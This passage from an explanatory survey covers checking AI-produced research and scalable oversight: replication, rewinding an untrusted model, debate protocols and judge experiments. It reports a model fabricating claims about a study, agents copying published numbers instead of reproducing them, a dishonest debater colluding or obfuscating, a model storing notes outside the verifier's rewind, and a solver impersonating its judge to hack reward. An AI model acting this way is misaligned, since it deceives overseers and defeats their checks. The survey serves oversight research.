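A model auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, though two of the catches relied on wrong calculations. The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 correct reports, but eight of those flags pointed to real faults in how Dong had built those reports. Rerunning the programs missed four faults in which the correct output was close to zero, because the difference fell within the permitted tolerance.

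### Correct numbers and a wrong conclusion

Suppose an AI system develops a new method for answering questions and reports that the method gets 90% right. An earlier paper reports 86% for an older method, so the AI system concludes that its method is better. A verifier reruns the code for both methods and gets exactly the same scores.

But the scores come from different test sets. In the first, 80% of the questions are easy, and in the second only half are. Suppose the new method answers 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones correctly, while the older method answers 96% and 76%. The new method's score on the first set is

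0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The same calculation gives the other three scores:

| Method | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| New | 90% (reported) | 82.5% |
| Older | 92% | 86% (reported) |

The older method is better on both sets. The verifier could have found this by running both methods on the same questions, but not by rerunning the original comparison.

A score can also mislead when the system has used the test answers to choose its settings. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a method on 400 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance moves each score by about two points. If the scores vary independently, the best will be nearly 84% on average. Rerunning the best version on the same questions will reproduce its score exactly, but its expected score on new questions is only 80%. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which tests the integrity of AI research systems,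 counts undisclosed tuning of this kind as fabrication.

The text around a correct table can be wrong too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 helped prepare a paper in September 2026. The model presented accurate tables but made three unsupported claims about the study's design, including one about the purpose of a script. The paper's author noticed inconsistencies and checked the original files. The model then admitted that it had fabricated the claims.

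The audit of ScientistOne does not verify conclusions, and Meng and colleagues list this among the harder problems that remain.

### Three kinds of replication

A verifier can rerun the original code on the original data, write a new program from the paper's description, or test the claim on new data. Each method can find errors that the others miss.

| Error | Rerunning the code | Reimplementing the method | Using the old code on new data |
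|---|---|---|---|
| The paper misreports the score | Finds it | Usually finds it | Finds it only if the gap is large |
| The code calculates the score wrongly | Misses it | Finds it, unless the new code repeats the mistake | Misses it |
| The code uses a different method from the paper | Misses it | May find it, if the results differ | Misses it |
| The system tuned its settings on the test answers | Misses it | Misses it if the settings stay the same | Finds it if the effect is large |
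| The compared scores come from different test sets | Misses it | Finds it if both methods run on one set | Finds it if both methods run on one set |

A different result is easiest to interpret after a simple rerun, because the cause must be the paper, the code or the computer it runs on. If a reimplementation gives a different result, the new program may have a bug, or the paper may have left out a detail. A different result on new data may mean that the original finding was a fluke, or only that it does not hold for that kind of data.

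Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, report a real case in which recalculating a table from the supplied data gave the published values, although the data did not match the audited paper. One AI agent also read the code that had generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the one in the paper. Three other agents followed instructions from the audited paper's authors to assemble the table from saved results, and did not rerun the experiments.

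### Where people remain necessary

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim in a paper from the artefact that a tool checks, such as a script or a formal proof. Statistical software can correctly analyse the data it receives, but it can't check whether they are the data the paper describes. Similarly, Lean can check the proof of a theorem, but not whether the theorem matches its English version. Agreement among several AI systems doesn't establish that the artefact matches the claim, because they may all have misread the claim in the same way.

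Eigner and colleagues propose that a person make decisions at four points:

- Before the checks, the person states the claims and what would count as confirming them.
- After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted any ambiguous claims. "The largest value is 0.37", for example, could mean exactly 0.37 or a rounded figure.
- After an audit has compared the claims with what the tools checked, the person decides what to do about each mismatch.
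- At the end, the person confirms doubtful entries in the record of which work was human and which was AI.

So far they have demonstrated this process on only two mathematical claims. The conference audit by Dong and colleagues gives more practical evidence. It covered 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X 2026 conference. The papers' authors filled in a checklist explaining how to reproduce each result and what might prevent it. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had 30 minutes to check each result.

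The agent got code to produce fresh output for 48 results and failed for 85. In 68 of the 85 failures, it judged that the authors had nothing to fix. For example, some experiments took too long, and some authors had already said they could supply only a demonstration. Three of the 48 successful runs needed attention because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

Human reviewers approved every request before it went to the authors, and compared each regenerated figure with the original. They sent 20 requests, 14 of which concerned missing code. After the authors replied, the agent recommended closing 15. The reviewers closed two more without further replies. In one of these, the agent had reported a calculation as missing when it was in another part of the code. In the other, a reviewer accepted that nobody would measure all the running times again. That decision depended on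 what the conference required, which the agent could not determine by running code. The last three requests were closed after the authors explained more.

### What reruns cost and how well agents do them

Rerunning an experiment usually takes about as much computing as running it the first time. But a research system may try dozens of versions before it settles on one, and the verifier needs to rerun only the version in the paper. This still takes a lot of computing if the final experiment means training a large model. Limits on time or computing prevented a full reproduction of 68 of the 133 results at STAI-X. The fixed rules in VeriLoop take almost no computing by comparison, so an auditor can apply them to every paper and save reruns for the results that matter most.

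The agent that directs the reruns also costs money. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on ten of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used an average of 25 million tokens per paper. With the authors' checklists, the audit took a median of 40 minutes. According to Kong and colleagues, FARS used 11.4 billion tokens to produce its 100 papers, or 114 million each. Judging by these two systems, even an audit with strict time limits can use about a fifth as many tokens as producing the paper.

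Many systems do not release enough material for an exact rerun. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of the 24 research systems it examined released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records that a verifier needs to reproduce a run.

Current agents are useful but inconsistent at this work. In three repeats of the STAI-X audit on the same 39 results, the agent recommended that the authors act on 22, 25 and 21 of them. Dong and colleagues describe agents that could not reproduce a social science result because materials were missing, and that sometimes returned the number printed in the paper instead. Hiding the published number until the agent has finished would prevent this. Agents can also report errors in a paper that is correct. A project to reproduce papers from ICML, a major machine learning conference, withdrew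 one such report after its organisers found that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

These results mostly concern code that the original authors supplied. Reimplementing a method from its description is harder, because the agent has to fill in whatever the paper leaves out. Kong and colleagues warn that AI-written research code can run and still implement the wrong algorithm, so a verifier that relies on a reimplementation also has to check the new code.

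## Questioning an untrusted model by rewinding it

A verifier can sometimes check a long computation by questioning the model that carried it out, even if the model may lie. This can take far less work than rerunning the computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this by rewinding the model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking the next one, so the model answers each question without any information about the others.

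One example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. Each verdict depends on many smaller judgments about what the documents show. A legal expert could check any one of these judgments, but checking them all would cost too much.

### Why human judgment defeats the classical proofs

Computer scientists call the expert in this example an oracle, meaning a source that a computation can consult but whose inner workings the verifier can't see. A database or the web can also be an oracle.

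A weak verifier can check a great deal when the computation has no oracle. The best-known result, IP = PSPACE, shows that a verifier can question one powerful prover and check its answer in polynomial time. This works for every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, even if solving it takes exponentially many steps.

The proof of this result turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "p and q" becomes the product pq. The verifier can then test the formula at other values, such as p = 3 and q = 5, where a false claim is very likely to give an inconsistent result. With an oracle, the verifier would also need the oracle's answers at such values, but an expert who answers yes or no to written questions can't provide them.

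IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning that it does not hold with every oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no efficient method with a single prover can cover every computation that consults an oracle. For example, suppose the oracle is an expert, and a computation asks it a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a verifier who skips even one question could accept a wrong output.

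### Debate and the truthful debater

A second model can help with such cases. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. It shows that with optimal play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, whereas a judge working alone can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. This result does relativize, meaning that it still holds when the debaters and the judge all have access to the same oracle.

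The 2018 theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest model can win with limited computing power, even against an unlimited opponent. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest version:

1. The first debater writes out every step of the computation, including a predicted answer to each question for the human.
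2. The second debater points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking the human at most one question. The first debater wins if the step is right, and the second wins if it is wrong.

In the example of the million questions, an honest opponent would point to a false answer, and the judge would need to check only that one. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. A more elaborate version allows for people who sometimes answer the same question differently.

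The guarantee fails if both debaters act to make the false answer win. The second debater can point to a correct step, and the judge will then accept the first debater's conclusion. Guan and colleagues compare assuming that one debater is truthful to having one of the powerful models on the verifier's side, and note that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is trustworthy.

### Obfuscated arguments

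An honest debater may also lose because it can't find the error. The 2024 protocol requires a full transcript in steps that people can judge, and that transcript may be too long to write. In a recursive debate, the first debater instead breaks the claim into a few subclaims, the second picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that the judge can check.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report a serious weakness in this approach, which they found while testing debates between people. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. Efficient tests show that the number is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and argue that it has no prime factor below X and none above. The honest debater knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but can't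 tell which without finding a factor. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges, nearly all the resulting subclaims are true, and a judge who checks a few will probably find nothing wrong.

The judge would see much the same thing if the argument were long and correct. One debater would say that every step is probably right, and the other that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example itself to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no obvious way to distinguish them from honest arguments.

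In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have one model, the prover, break a claim into subclaims and another, the estimator, assign each a probability. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, so the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument. If neither model can locate the flaw, the estimator wins by giving the subclaims low probabilities.

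This protocol can reject a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would overturn its conclusion. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that is stable under such changes. The estimator's protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability using the wrong probabilities. The protocol still relies on training two models to compete, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists the success of that training among the claims a developer would have to defend.

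### Computations that tolerate some false answers

Barnes and Christiano concluded that random checks of a large argument are enough only if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a method that needs only one prover. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose a computation puts 1,000 questions to an expert and outputs "yes" if more than half the answers are yes. If 700 answers are yes, changing 199 of them to no leaves 501, so the output stays the same. Changing 200 leaves exactly half, so the output becomes "no". The computation is therefore robust to changes in 19.9% of the answers on this input.

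In other computations, an early answer determines which questions come later. The definition allows for this by comparing each answer with the oracle's answer to the same question, even if an earlier false answer led to that question.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output that depends on all their answers being right isn't very reliable.

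### The protocol step by step

In Guan and colleagues' protocol, the verifier has a description of the computation, an input x, the model's claimed output a, and access to the oracle.

1. The model runs the computation and prepares a record of every step, including a claimed answer to each question for the oracle. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code but does not send it.
2. The verifier reads a few places in the encoded record to check that the claimed answers really lead to the output a.
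3. The verifier picks some of the oracle questions at random and, with the model's help, recovers each question and its claimed answer from the record.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle, and accepts if every answer matches and the earlier checks passed.

Step 2 avoids the difficulty with IP = PSPACE by taking the claimed answers as given. What remains is ordinary logic, which the verifier can turn into arithmetic. In step 4, the oracle answers only ordinary questions.

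The code makes a false record easier to detect. A simple version treats a record of 1,000 numbers as 1,000 points on the graph of a polynomial of degree at most 999, then extends that curve to 10,000 points. Two different curves of this kind agree at no more than 999 points, so changing a single number in the record changes at least 9,001 of the 10,000 points. A verifier who checks a few random points will almost certainly see a difference.

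Now suppose that a is wrong. If at most a share ε of the claimed answers were false, robustness would guarantee the correct output. But step 2 has established that the claimed answers lead to a, so more than a share ε must be false. As with any spot check, t random checks all miss the false answers with probability less than

(1 − ε)^t

At ε = 5%, 22 checks reduce the chance that every check misses to about 32%, just under a third. Steps 2 and 3 can also fail, each with probability at most one twelfth, so the actual protocol uses (ln 6)/ε checks, rounded up, which is 36 at ε = 5%. The chance that all 36 miss is below one sixth, so the total error is at most one third.

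The number of checks depends on ε but not on the length of the computation. A computation that consults the oracle a billion times needs the same 36 checks as one that consults it a thousand times, if both are 5% robust.

### How rewinding fixes the answers

All of this assumes the record stays fixed while the verifier reads it. If the model never sends the record, it could make up each entry when the verifier asks for it.

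For example, suppose four points are all connected to one another, and a model falsely claims to have coloured them with three colours so that no two connected points match. The verifier picks two points and asks for their colours. The model can pass every such test by answering "red" for the first point and, after hearing both questions, choosing "blue" for the second.

With rewinding, the verifier saves the model's state before asking anything. It asks for the colour of the first point, restores the saved state, and asks for the colour of the second. Each answer can then depend only on the saved state and the point asked about, so the model's possible answers form one fixed colouring. With four points and three colours, at least two points must share a colour. There are six pairs, so testing a pair chosen at random reveals a shared colour with probability at least one sixth.

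The full protocol does the same with the encoded record. To read one place in the record, the verifier restores the model to the moment when the model fixed that part. Guan and colleagues prove that the model can then do no better than if it had written the whole record in advance. Barnes and Christiano had already used a similar idea in debates, where one debater could question a saved copy of the other that had no access to the later part of the debate.

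A verifier could instead question two copies of the model that cannot communicate with each other. It would ask the first copy all its questions, repeat one of them at random to the second, and reject if the answers differ. This gives a much weaker guarantee, because the repeated question may not be the one the first copy answered inconsistently. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the original chance of accepting a false claim is one third, the known bound on that chance rises to 99.3%.

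### The main theorem

Suppose the computation is a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates, where each gate performs one logical step or consults the oracle. Õ, like O, means "up to a constant multiple", but it also ignores factors that grow only as powers of a logarithm. If the circuit is ε-robust on the given input and its questions to the oracle are short, Guan and colleagues prove the following:

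- An honest model always convinces the verifier of a correct output.
- A dishonest model convinces the verifier of a wrong output with probability at most 1/3, however much computing power it has.
- The verifier asks the oracle O(1/ε) questions and takes Õ(n + m + 1/ε) steps.
- The honest model takes O(n + m + S) + Õ(1/ε) steps, which is close to the cost of the computation itself.
- The exchange takes O(log(n + m + S)) rounds.

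The verifier must first read the whole circuit, which takes Õ(n + m + S) steps, but only once for any number of inputs. It can reduce the error by repeating the protocol from the model's initial state. Thirteen runs bring the error below one in a million and, at ε = 5%, take 468 questions to the oracle.

| Method | Questions to the oracle | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | A constant number | One debater is truthful and can write a full transcript that people can judge |
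| One prover, no cryptography | Õ(d/ε), where d is the number of successive stages of questions | The computation is robust, and the verifier can afford work that grows with its size |
| One prover, cryptographic commitments | O(1/ε) | The computation is robust, and the prover can't break the cryptography |
| One prover, rewinding | O(1/ε) | The computation is robust, and the verifier can restore the prover's entire state |

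The second and third methods are from Chen and colleagues, who also found a method that uses a single question and doesn't require robustness if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be written as such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to write human judgment as one.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues measured the resources their protocol uses on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier like the judge in Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate experiment. It classifies an image from only six pixels, with 59.4% accuracy. Each circuit queried the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and computed whether it classified more than half of them as a given digit.

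The circuits had between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) views. They could typically withstand changes to about 31% of the answers, so the verifier needed few checks even with a permitted error of less than one in a trillion.

| Views | Questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time, relative to running the circuit | Model's time, relative to running the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
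| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

All figures are medians over up to 50 images. Checking became faster than running the circuit at about seven million views. The researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each question took only a fraction of a nanosecond. With a realistic oracle, the threshold would be much lower. If each question required an expert's time, asking 76 instead of thousands would save far more time than the rest of the protocol takes.

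The experiment doesn't show that the protocol is useful for this task. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate the majority by querying the classifier on a similar number of random views, without questioning a model. The protocol is needed for computations that process the classifier's answers further or use them to choose later queries, which these circuits did not do. The researchers also selected images whose smallest circuits were at least 12.5% robust, so the results provide little evidence about how common robustness is.

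### Comparison with cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can also stop a model from changing its record. In Chen and colleagues' version, the model commits to the record with a Merkle tree, the same structure that lets an auditor detect changes to a provider's logs. This works only if the model lacks the computing power to break the hash function.

Guan and colleagues worry that AI will weaken such assumptions. They cite the AI-discovered results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a preprint of 28 October 2026. Assuming those results, the preprint gives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and many digital signatures are secure only if that problem is hard. The algorithm doesn't attack hash functions, but rewinding needs no assumptions about hash functions or discrete logarithms.

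Rewinding can also reduce the prover's work. Flock is a fast cryptographic system for proving that a computer has correctly calculated a large batch of hashes. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's underlying proof but replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. On the largest batch, proving time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. The prover no longer hashed the record and could leave parts of the encoding unfinished until the verifier requested them.

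Some of the gain comes from a lower security level. A dishonest user of Flock can keep trying in private until a false proof happens to pass, so Flock is designed so that success takes about 2^128 steps. A model under the verifier's control gets only one attempt, so a chance of about 2^−42 of accepting a false proof is low enough.

Rewinding works only for someone who controls the machine that runs the model, such as its developer or an auditor with full access. A customer can check a company's cryptographic proof without access to the company's computers.

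### How many real tasks are robust?

Robustness can be a demanding condition, as Chen and colleagues' example of a legal contract shows. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if an expert approves every one. If all the passages are good, changing one of the expert's answers from yes to no changes the verdict, so the computation is not robust.

They suggest adding redundancy, such as by taking the majority answer of several experts. This protects against occasional mistakes but not against a model that chooses where to lie. With 101 experts per passage there are 101,000 answers, and changing 51 of them, all about the same passage, reverses the verdict. The computation is only about 0.05% robust, so the protocol needs about 3,600 questions. Asking one expert about each of the 1,000 passages would take fewer questions. Adding more experts doesn't help, because the total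 number of answers grows as fast as the number needed to reverse one verdict.

Redundancy works better when the output depends on the overall weight of many judgments, as in the digit experiment. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks have this property. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough for random checks to work.

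The method also requires knowing how robust the computation is. If the verifier assumes 5% but the true figure is 0.1%, a model may need to falsify only slightly more than 0.1% of the answers. The 36 checks would then miss every false answer about 96% of the time.

### Controlling the model and describing the task

The guarantee against lies disappears if the model can keep notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind, such as in a file on another computer. In the colouring puzzle, the model could record the first question there, read the note after the rewind and choose a different colour for the second point. The verifier therefore has to cut off the network and any outside tools that could store information, or rewind them as well. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices. Guan and colleagues suggest running the model on trusted hardware or in a virtual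 machine, a simulated computer whose whole state the verifier can save.

The theorem doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the model's state. For a large model, each restoration means copying a large amount of data, and the protocol requires one before each place the verifier reads.

Honest models can also fail the checks. The theorem assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and that the model can consult it freely. In practice, a model would have to predict what the expert will say. If it predicted correctly 98% of the time, it would pass all 36 checks only 48% of the time, even when its output was right. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to protect equally well against lies.

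Finally, someone has to write the task down as a circuit. This is feasible for a fixed procedure, such as a review of medical studies with set rules for which studies to include, which questions to ask about each and how to combine the answers, but not when people want the model's help because they don't know how to do the task themselves. Chen and colleagues list that case as an open problem.

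## Helping a weak judge with critics and clearer answers

A judge can read a stronger model's answer and the arguments about it even when nobody can write the task as a circuit or a formal theorem. Debate theory predicts what happens when the debaters play as well as possible, but researchers have to measure how real judges respond to real arguments.

### How the experiments work

The experiments compare how well a weaker judge does under different conditions:

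- alone, with only the question and the proposed answer
- with one adviser, a stronger model that argues for an answer (researchers call this consultancy)
- after a debate, in which a second model can argue against the first

The condition with one adviser is closest to everyday use because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer usually hears from a single model.

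Researchers hope to use these methods on questions that nobody can answer independently, but they have to test them on questions whose answers they know and withhold from the judge. Without known answers, they could not tell whether an argument had persuaded the judge of something true or false.

Debate experiments have to record how accurate the judge was before the debate, because high accuracy afterward doesn't show that the debate helped. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was right 86% of the time before reading debates and about 85% of the time afterward.

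### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids two common designs that can make debate look better than it is. Some experiments hide a text from the judge, so debaters can help just by quoting it. Others make a lone adviser defend a wrong answer half the time, which a model answering honestly would not do. In this paper, the judge sees the whole problem, and the stronger model defends an answer it chose itself.

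In the debates, a critic reads the proposed answer and decides whether it agrees. The two models then write two rounds of arguments, and the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each label, let P be the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right, and R the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. The F1 score for the label is

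2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average for the two labels. If 80% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

The table compares debate to using one adviser. The percentages in brackets are the share of problems each model solved alone, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect.

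| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points | below 0.001 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points | below 0.01 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points | below 0.01 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points | 0.23 |
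| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points | 0.93 |

The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance with one adviser and reduced the advantage of debate to 7.3 points.

In the three pairs that gained, debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 points and barely changed the false rejection rate. A lone adviser makes the judge more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but a critic can point to an input that makes the program fail. If half of a model's answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of those, lowering the false acceptance rate from 30% to 20% raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 75% to 82%.

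### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two.

To help, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. For gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone is not enough.

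The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues counted how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. After full debates, the judges in the successful pairs did so at least 91% of the time. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% with one adviser to 31% after a debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. When a critic was present, these two judges tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them.

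Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only the opening statements did about as well as those who read the full debate, and reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. An auditor using existing models could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rebuttals. Independence matters because, on the programming problems, a second adviser arguing for its own answer still did worse than debate.

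The study can't show whether either condition is enough without the other, because it tested only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. Their judges scored within three points of the critic after seeing its view, so the judge's reliability depended heavily on the critic's. None of these critics had instructions to mislead the judge.

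### Human and AI judges with assigned debaters

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and tested them on claims about ten scientific and technological topics. About half the participants started with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one. In one example, the judge had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably choose the second answer, which is wrong.

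Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true and false claims, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Unlike the critics in the previous study, they could not choose their side.

| Human judges | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, majority vote in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

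The voting results come from regrouping people's individual answers, not from separate experiments. The p-values allow for the number of comparisons.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two claims, so people who answered at random after reading the debate would also have improved. The final accuracy corresponds to 53 correct answers from 92 people, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The experiment shows that debate can change mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't clearly show that debate makes an individual judge better than chance.

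More confident judgments were more often correct. Of the judgments people made after reading a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were correct. Among judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further.

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Some of these judges started with no instructions about what to believe:

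| AI judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

In another test, the researchers instructed the models to start from a true or false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were statistically significant. Debate helped some AI judges in some conditions, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

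Larger panels of AI judges were not more accurate. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Panels of seven that mixed models and personas improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. As with proof checkers and software tests, copies of one verifier add little protection against the errors they share.

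### Letting the advisers change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with a joint search for the answer. Two advisers start with different answers. In each turn, they identify the point their disagreement depends on (the "crux"), and each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

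The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. These strong models acted as advisers, with GPT-4o paired with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 paired with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Two advisers who do not interact | 57.0% |
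| Debate between assigned positions | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. In eight of them, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The average gain was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi as advisers but only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude, which did better still when they advised the judge separately.

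Choosing between the two advisers at random would have been right half the time, so debate gave these judges no advantage over chance. Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed very little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Following the more accurate adviser in each pair, with no discussion, would have given 64.6% accuracy.

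Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, so the method is unsuitable for checking a system that may be dishonest. They also warn of "agreement traps", in which both advisers settle on the same wrong answer and the judge has no disagreement to alert it. The method's advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, who did about three points better with debate.

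### Why the results conflict

Debate beat a single adviser in three of the five pairs in Elasky and colleagues' study. It did not beat a single adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiments when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, and it did worse than two separate advisers in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The effect sizes are hard to compare because Elasky and colleagues measured macro-F1, while the other two teams measured accuracy.

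One likely reason for the conflict is that an objection tells the judge more in some setups than in others. If the critic is free to agree, an objection is itself evidence that the answer is wrong. If the researchers assign opposite positions, someone objects to every answer, so the judge has to rely on the arguments alone. Disagreement resolution restores some of this information by letting an adviser concede. But an untrustworthy model could object or concede strategically, so neither disagreement resolution nor a critic who is free to agree offers the protection that debate is meant to provide in theory.

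Another reason may be how much the judge already knows. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. Their AI judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, and most of the judges started with an accuracy above 84%, which left little room to improve. For a programming problem, by contrast, a critic can supply a new fact that the judge can check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

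Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters, and Gemma-3-4B too weak to follow them. The human judges fit this explanation less well, because they improved even though their gap was presumably the largest. The researchers did not vary the gap directly, and they call this interpretation tentative.

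### Training the critic

The critics in these studies were existing models that nobody had trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a critic to do so. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model earns a reward when an AI judge approves its answer. The model can earn more reward by solving more problems or by reward hacking, which here means exploiting the judge's mistakes.

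The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The same model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. They used the true answers only to measure the results.

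Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The steady accuracy matters more in practice than the two extra points, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

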